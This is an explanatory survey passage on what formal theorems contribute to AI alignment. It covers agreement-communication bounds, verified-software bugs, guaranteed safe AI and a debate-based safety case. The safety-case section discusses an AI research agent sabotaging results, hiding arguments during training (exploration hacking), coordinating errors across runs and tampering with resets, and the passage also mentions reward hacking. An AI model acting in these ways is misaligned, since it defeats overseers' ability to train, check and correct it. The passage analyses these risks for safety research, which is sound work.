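Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces a footnote from a revised version of the paper that explicitly states the premise that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for winning, and sometimes not. The original conclusion already included a caution that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

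### How much communication agreement requires

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, presented at AAAI-26, Nayebi (2026) proves a different kind of pessimistic result, about the resources alignment requires. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state in a finite list. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective.

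Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every possible method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

With 10 objectives, five agents and an ε of 0.001, this product is about 2,500 if we take logarithms to base 2. With ten agents it is about 10,000. (The proof gives the rate of growth, so these are not predictions of actual bit counts.) For a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a common prior, the bound becomes

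M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With a million states and a ν of 0.1, the five agents' product rises to about 25 million. Nayebi also gives procedures that do reach agreement, so the task is possible in principle, but the time they need can grow exponentially with D when the agents have limited computing power.

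Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, a precursor to this work, assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and ends in exact agreement. Nayebi drops both assumptions. Nayebi also allows many humans, robots and objectives, whereas cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, has one of each. The analysis covers noisy messages, agents with limited computing power, and human judgements that take more resources than a machine's. But it still assumes that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, that there are finitely many states, that everyone knows how each message changes what the others can rule out, and that nobody lies or tampers with the messages.

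Assuming idealised agents weakens this theorem less than it would weaken a reassuring one. The off-switch game looked safer than it is because it assumed a rational overseer. Here, if perfect reasoners who never lie need a certain number of bits to reach agreement, weaker or less honest ones should need at least as many. Nayebi makes this argument, and it is sound for the assumptions about the agents' abilities.

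The proof does not cover the definition of alignment as agreement, which may be too strict. A coding assistant could be safe without sharing its user's expectations about every objective, as long as it stops when told to. The definition may also be too loose, because it compares the agents' expectations only with one another, so they could all wrongly agree that a dangerous plan is harmless. Like the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted reward, the bound concerns the hardest cases, so a particular set of human values might be much easier to agree on. Nayebi advises settling on a small set of values, and the five ranked utilities for corrigible agents are a proposal of that kind.

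Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and the agents can examine only a limited sample. The supporting proof concerns two agents whose beliefs differ by a tiny amount ν. Agents that rely on random sampling need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin comparing their views. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, as e^(−D), then 1/ν is already about 485 million for 20 states. Random checks can therefore miss rare dangers. The conclusion about reward hacking depends on a further premise, that some system will find and exploit the states its overseers missed, because no agent in the proof is searching for undeserved reward. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety. This avoids the need for so many random samples only if the overseers have some idea where those states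 are.

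## What a theorem with unmet assumptions is still good for

Almost every theorem discussed so far assumes something that is false of real AI systems. Researchers disagree about how much such theorems are worth.

### The case for proving things anyway

A theorem of the form "if X holds, the system is safe" means that the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to hold. The theorem therefore helps if we are more confident of X than we were of the system's safety, even if nobody has proved X. Suppose a system were provably safe as long as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true. Switching it on would be a good bet, although the conjecture is unproven.

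An engineer who was 60 percent sure that a system is safe and 90 percent sure of X can't keep both numbers after seeing the proof that X implies safety. She may become 90 percent sure that the system is safe, or she may decide that she was too sure of X. Her confidence should also fall as the number of premises grows. If a theorem has ten independent premises and she is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is only about 60 percent, not counting any premises that nobody has noticed.

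A theorem can still be useful when its assumptions are only approximately true. Engineers design bridges with Newton's physics, which is wrong by an amount that doesn't matter for bridges. Some alignment theorems also tolerate small errors. Overman and Bayati proved that when the robot's and the human's rewards differ slightly, the bound on the human's loss grows only in proportion to the difference. In Carey's game, however, one wrong sign makes the off switch useless. Proving a version of a theorem that includes the error can often show how quickly its conclusion weakens as the error grows.

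Defenders of theorems see unrealistic assumptions as a starting point. A theorist begins with a simple case, checks the result against experience where possible, and then loosens the assumptions one at a time. Work on the off-switch game has roughly followed this path. It began with a rational human, and later versions considered humans who make mistakes, see less than the robot, or find its requests burdensome. Each change revealed another condition on which the robot's deference depends.

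Theorems can also cover systems that don't exist yet, which nobody can test. This matters most if the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from. If developers can instead study each generation of AI systems and correct its faults before building the next, they need proofs less. So part of the dispute is about how quickly AI will advance and how much warning its failures will give.

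### Confidence that nobody has earned

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay by Adam Shimi, lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make safely, but that may fail for powerful AI:

- The forces involved have known limits.
- Researchers can experiment on the thing itself.
- They can try again after a failure.
- They can predict the future by averaging over what is possible now.
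- They can study the thing apart from its surroundings.
- It responds to interventions in a straightforward way.

When one of these assumptions fails, it can cause others to fail. For example, if nobody knows the limits of what a system can do, they can't tell how bad a failed first attempt could be, so a second attempt may not be possible.

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has limited computation, and most of their guarantees depend on this. Shimi's main warning to theorists is against assuming a limit on an AI system's abilities just because it makes a proof possible. He calls this a wish, not an argument. He accepts three alternatives: solving the problem without a limit, finding a limit that really holds, or enforcing one, as BoMAI's sealed room is meant to do.

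In computer security, too, a proven guarantee can fail in practice when the model leaves out the system's surroundings. A proof about a cipher usually treats the cipher as pure mathematics, but an attacker may learn the secret key by measuring how much power the processor uses.

A harmless-looking simplification can reverse a result. Suppose training adjusts a single number x to make 5x² as small as possible. If x moves continuously downhill, it always approaches 0, which is easy to prove. A real computer moves x in jumps, each equal to the slope, 10x, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.25, each jump replaces x with x − 2.5x, or −1.5x, so x moves further from 0. An engineer would notice this at once, but might miss a subtler difference of the same kind in a network with billions of numbers.

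Critics add that nobody yet knows which theorems to prove, and that finding the right statement is harder than proving it. Some defenders agree. In *a brief case for theorems*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that stating the theorem and setting up the steps of its proof can be most of the work, and that this takes a lot of human judgement. If so, much of a theorem's value lies in its definitions. Everitt and colleagues had to give true and observed reward separate symbols before they could prove anything about tampering, and that distinction helps even people who never read the proofs.

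In the same discussion, one participant couldn't think of an area of security in which proofs help much. Others named cryptography, aircraft and trains, but one of them considered proofs about deep learning largely a failure. Another participant noted that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform that developed quickly and lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures, still did better than Cardano, a later platform that emphasised formal proof. The participant conceded that Ethereum's head start might explain this. The comparison also measures popularity, which is a poor guide to safety.

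### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Software provides more systematic evidence. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several computers work together as one service and may hold copies of the same data. The developers of all three had written proofs of correctness, and a computer had checked every step.

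A software verification proof shows that code meets its specification, a formal description of what the code should do. The proof assumes that the specification is right, the checking tools work, and the unverified code around the verified part behaves as expected. A shim is the layer of code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote tests, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also built a program that simulates faults such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They spent more than eight months on this and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

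| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server applied a duplicated update again and overwrote newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover crashed and the build tool reported success |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested something that was already certain to be true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

All 16 bugs came from mistaken assumptions rather than errors in the proofs. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

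One of those nine occurred while a server was running code generated from a verified program. A function listed the requests that a lagging computer had missed, and it ran out of memory if there were more than about 500,000. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

A bug in IronFleet's specification led to a disagreement about what the system was supposed to do. The specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, so when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did not include this requirement.

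Verification did seem to help where the developers had applied it. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems have far more features and users than the three research prototypes. But of the three prototypes, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs. The proofs also helped narrow the search for bugs, since a testing toolkit that ignored the verified parts could detect 13 of the 16. Three systems are a small sample, and the study excluded bugs in the operating system and the hardware.

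### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Defenders of such proofs can cite this study because the proofs apparently eliminated a difficult class of error, even though some of their assumptions were false, and narrowed the likely location of the remaining errors to a few hundred lines of code. Critics can point out that servers with proofs still crashed and lost data, and that one fault in IronFleet's tools could make the tools approve any program, correct or not.

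The comparison supports testing a theorem's assumptions separately from its proof. It gives less reason to expect that the remaining errors in AI will be few or easy to find. Programmers can specify a data store fairly precisely, for instance by requiring it to return the latest value written. Even so, experts disagreed about IronFleet. Nobody has a comparable specification for "do what the overseer wants".

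Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs partly to redundancy. Verified code misbehaves only if the developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools that hides it. In ordinary programming, the two mistakes match only by chance. Training, however, searches for behaviour that scores well, so if it rewards whatever satisfies a specification with a gap, it may well find behaviour that exploits the gap.

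Fonseca and colleagues were also testing research prototypes, so the developers could learn of a bug and work on it with little at stake, though some bugs, such as the memory failure, looked hard to fix. If an alignment theorem's assumptions fail for a dangerous system, its developers may not have the chance to fix the problem afterwards.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes making the model of the world part of the guarantee. A system would come with a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may prove that the system never breaks the specification, or give an upper limit on the probability that it does. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk to accept.

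The argument for this approach begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Or suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still do this about 37 percent of the time, so the record is weak evidence of safety even in conditions like those of the test. Tests also have hidden assumptions, such as that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, when they may drive more aggressively once they are used to self-driving cars.

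A world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid, and its world model assumes that demand rises by at most 3 percent in a minute. The verifier proves that a 3 percent reserve prevents blackouts. If the engineers worry about larger surges, they can raise the limit to 10 percent, but the system must then hold more than three times as much reserve. A more cautious model is more likely to be true, but its guarantee is harder to meet, and if the model is too cautious, no system would pass verification.

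ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a research programme at a British government funding agency, suggests balancing a grid as one possible demonstration, along with managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile networks. ARIA aims to show that AI with such guarantees can outperform existing operations and be more robust in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

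Critics doubt that anyone can extend this to general-purpose systems. A world model for an assistant that advises people has to include how people react to advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that harm and causation, which a specification may need, are hard to define formally. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes one kind of proposal as "wildly past the state of the art". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, people would keep using unverified systems for those tasks and would still have to deal with the risks.

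Making the world model explicit helps even if the critics are right, because outsiders can then challenge assumptions that might otherwise go unnoticed in the notation. They still have to judge whether the model's symbols match the world. BenchShield, the 2026 system for detecting reward hacking, has the same three parts on a small scale: a finite model of an evaluation, a list of forbidden breaches, and a program that checks every reachable state. Even there, isolating the grader worked less well in real tasks than in the model. Engineers had built that test environment themselves, so a model of a town or a company would presumably match reality less closely.

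### From a theorem about debate to a deployed system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one in which theorems are only part of the evidence. The system is a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company, slightly better than people do. The paper mainly examines the risk that the agent sabotages the research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

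People can't easily judge such an agent's work, so the developers train it through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. To save time, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. An argument about whether a long program works might shrink to a single function, then to one step of that function, and finally to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can check this last point without understanding the program.

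A dishonest debater can exploit the narrowing by splitting a false claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to work. One is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. If Bob has to name the false one, he can only guess, and he will be wrong 99 times in 100.

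Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) so that Bob only has to give a probability for each subclaim. He can say 99 percent for all of them, which is the best estimate either player could make. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't do this reliably, so her trick no longer works.

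The new rules can also defeat an honest Alice. If all 100 subclaims are true and Bob gives each a probability of 99 percent, he is only slightly wrong about each one. But his numbers allow for one subclaim always being false, which would ruin a conclusion that needs all 100. If the conclusion needs only 90, his numbers no longer give much reason to doubt it, because they imply one false subclaim on average, so the probability of 11 or more is at most 1/11, or about 9 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly affect its conclusion.

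An honest Alice provably wins against any dishonest Bob if she has a stable argument, built from subclaims that the players can settle. An honest Bob also provably wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, using not much more computation than she does. Instability therefore makes the method less useful without making it accept false answers.

These theorems model the human judge as a function that gives a fixed yes or no to every question, and the correct answer to a problem depends on what that function returns. If real judges share a bias, the theorems still hold, but "correct" then means correct according to the biased judges. An earlier preprint also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and corrected the error. By contrast, a computer had checked the proofs in the software study.

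Buhl and colleagues break their argument into four main claims, and they specify what evidence each would need:

| Claim | Role of proof | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible | Shows that efficient players of this quality exist | Evidence that training finds them and that the agent isn't holding back |
| An agent that debates this well is mostly right | Shows that a short debate approximates an exhaustive one | Reliable judges, stable arguments, and an exhaustive debate that reaches the truth |
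| The agent stays mostly right in use | None | Continued training that works as intended |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation from the error rate | Analysis of possible attacks and a secure datacentre |

The largest gap is in the first claim. An agent might avoid certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. They say their belief that exploration hacking is the main way for training to fail is mostly a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave a blank where evidence that the relevant arguments are stable should go. Their only evidence that ordinary training can find good debaters at all is a result about much simpler games.

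The second claim relies on an exhaustive debate that explores every argument and counterargument, which would be far too large to run in practice. Buhl and colleagues assume that it would reach the truth, but they list reasons for doubt. A debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. A good researcher's intuition may also be right even if it can't be defended step by step. Buhl and colleagues want experiments on how often human judges err. In existing experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it has not done so when both had the same or nearly the same information.

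To illustrate the last claim with made-up numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 percent of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of reaching 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent intent on sabotage wouldn't spread its errors at random. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, which is more than enough for sabotage if the agent can coordinate across runs. This is why the datacentre has to be reset between runs, and why the calculation fails if the agent can interfere with the reset.

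Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only settings that can tolerate a few errors, and they expect this to exclude the most dangerous systems.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because researchers have tended to use them to justify a finished system at deployment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which describes a system that nobody has built. The sketch's list of missing evidence became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.
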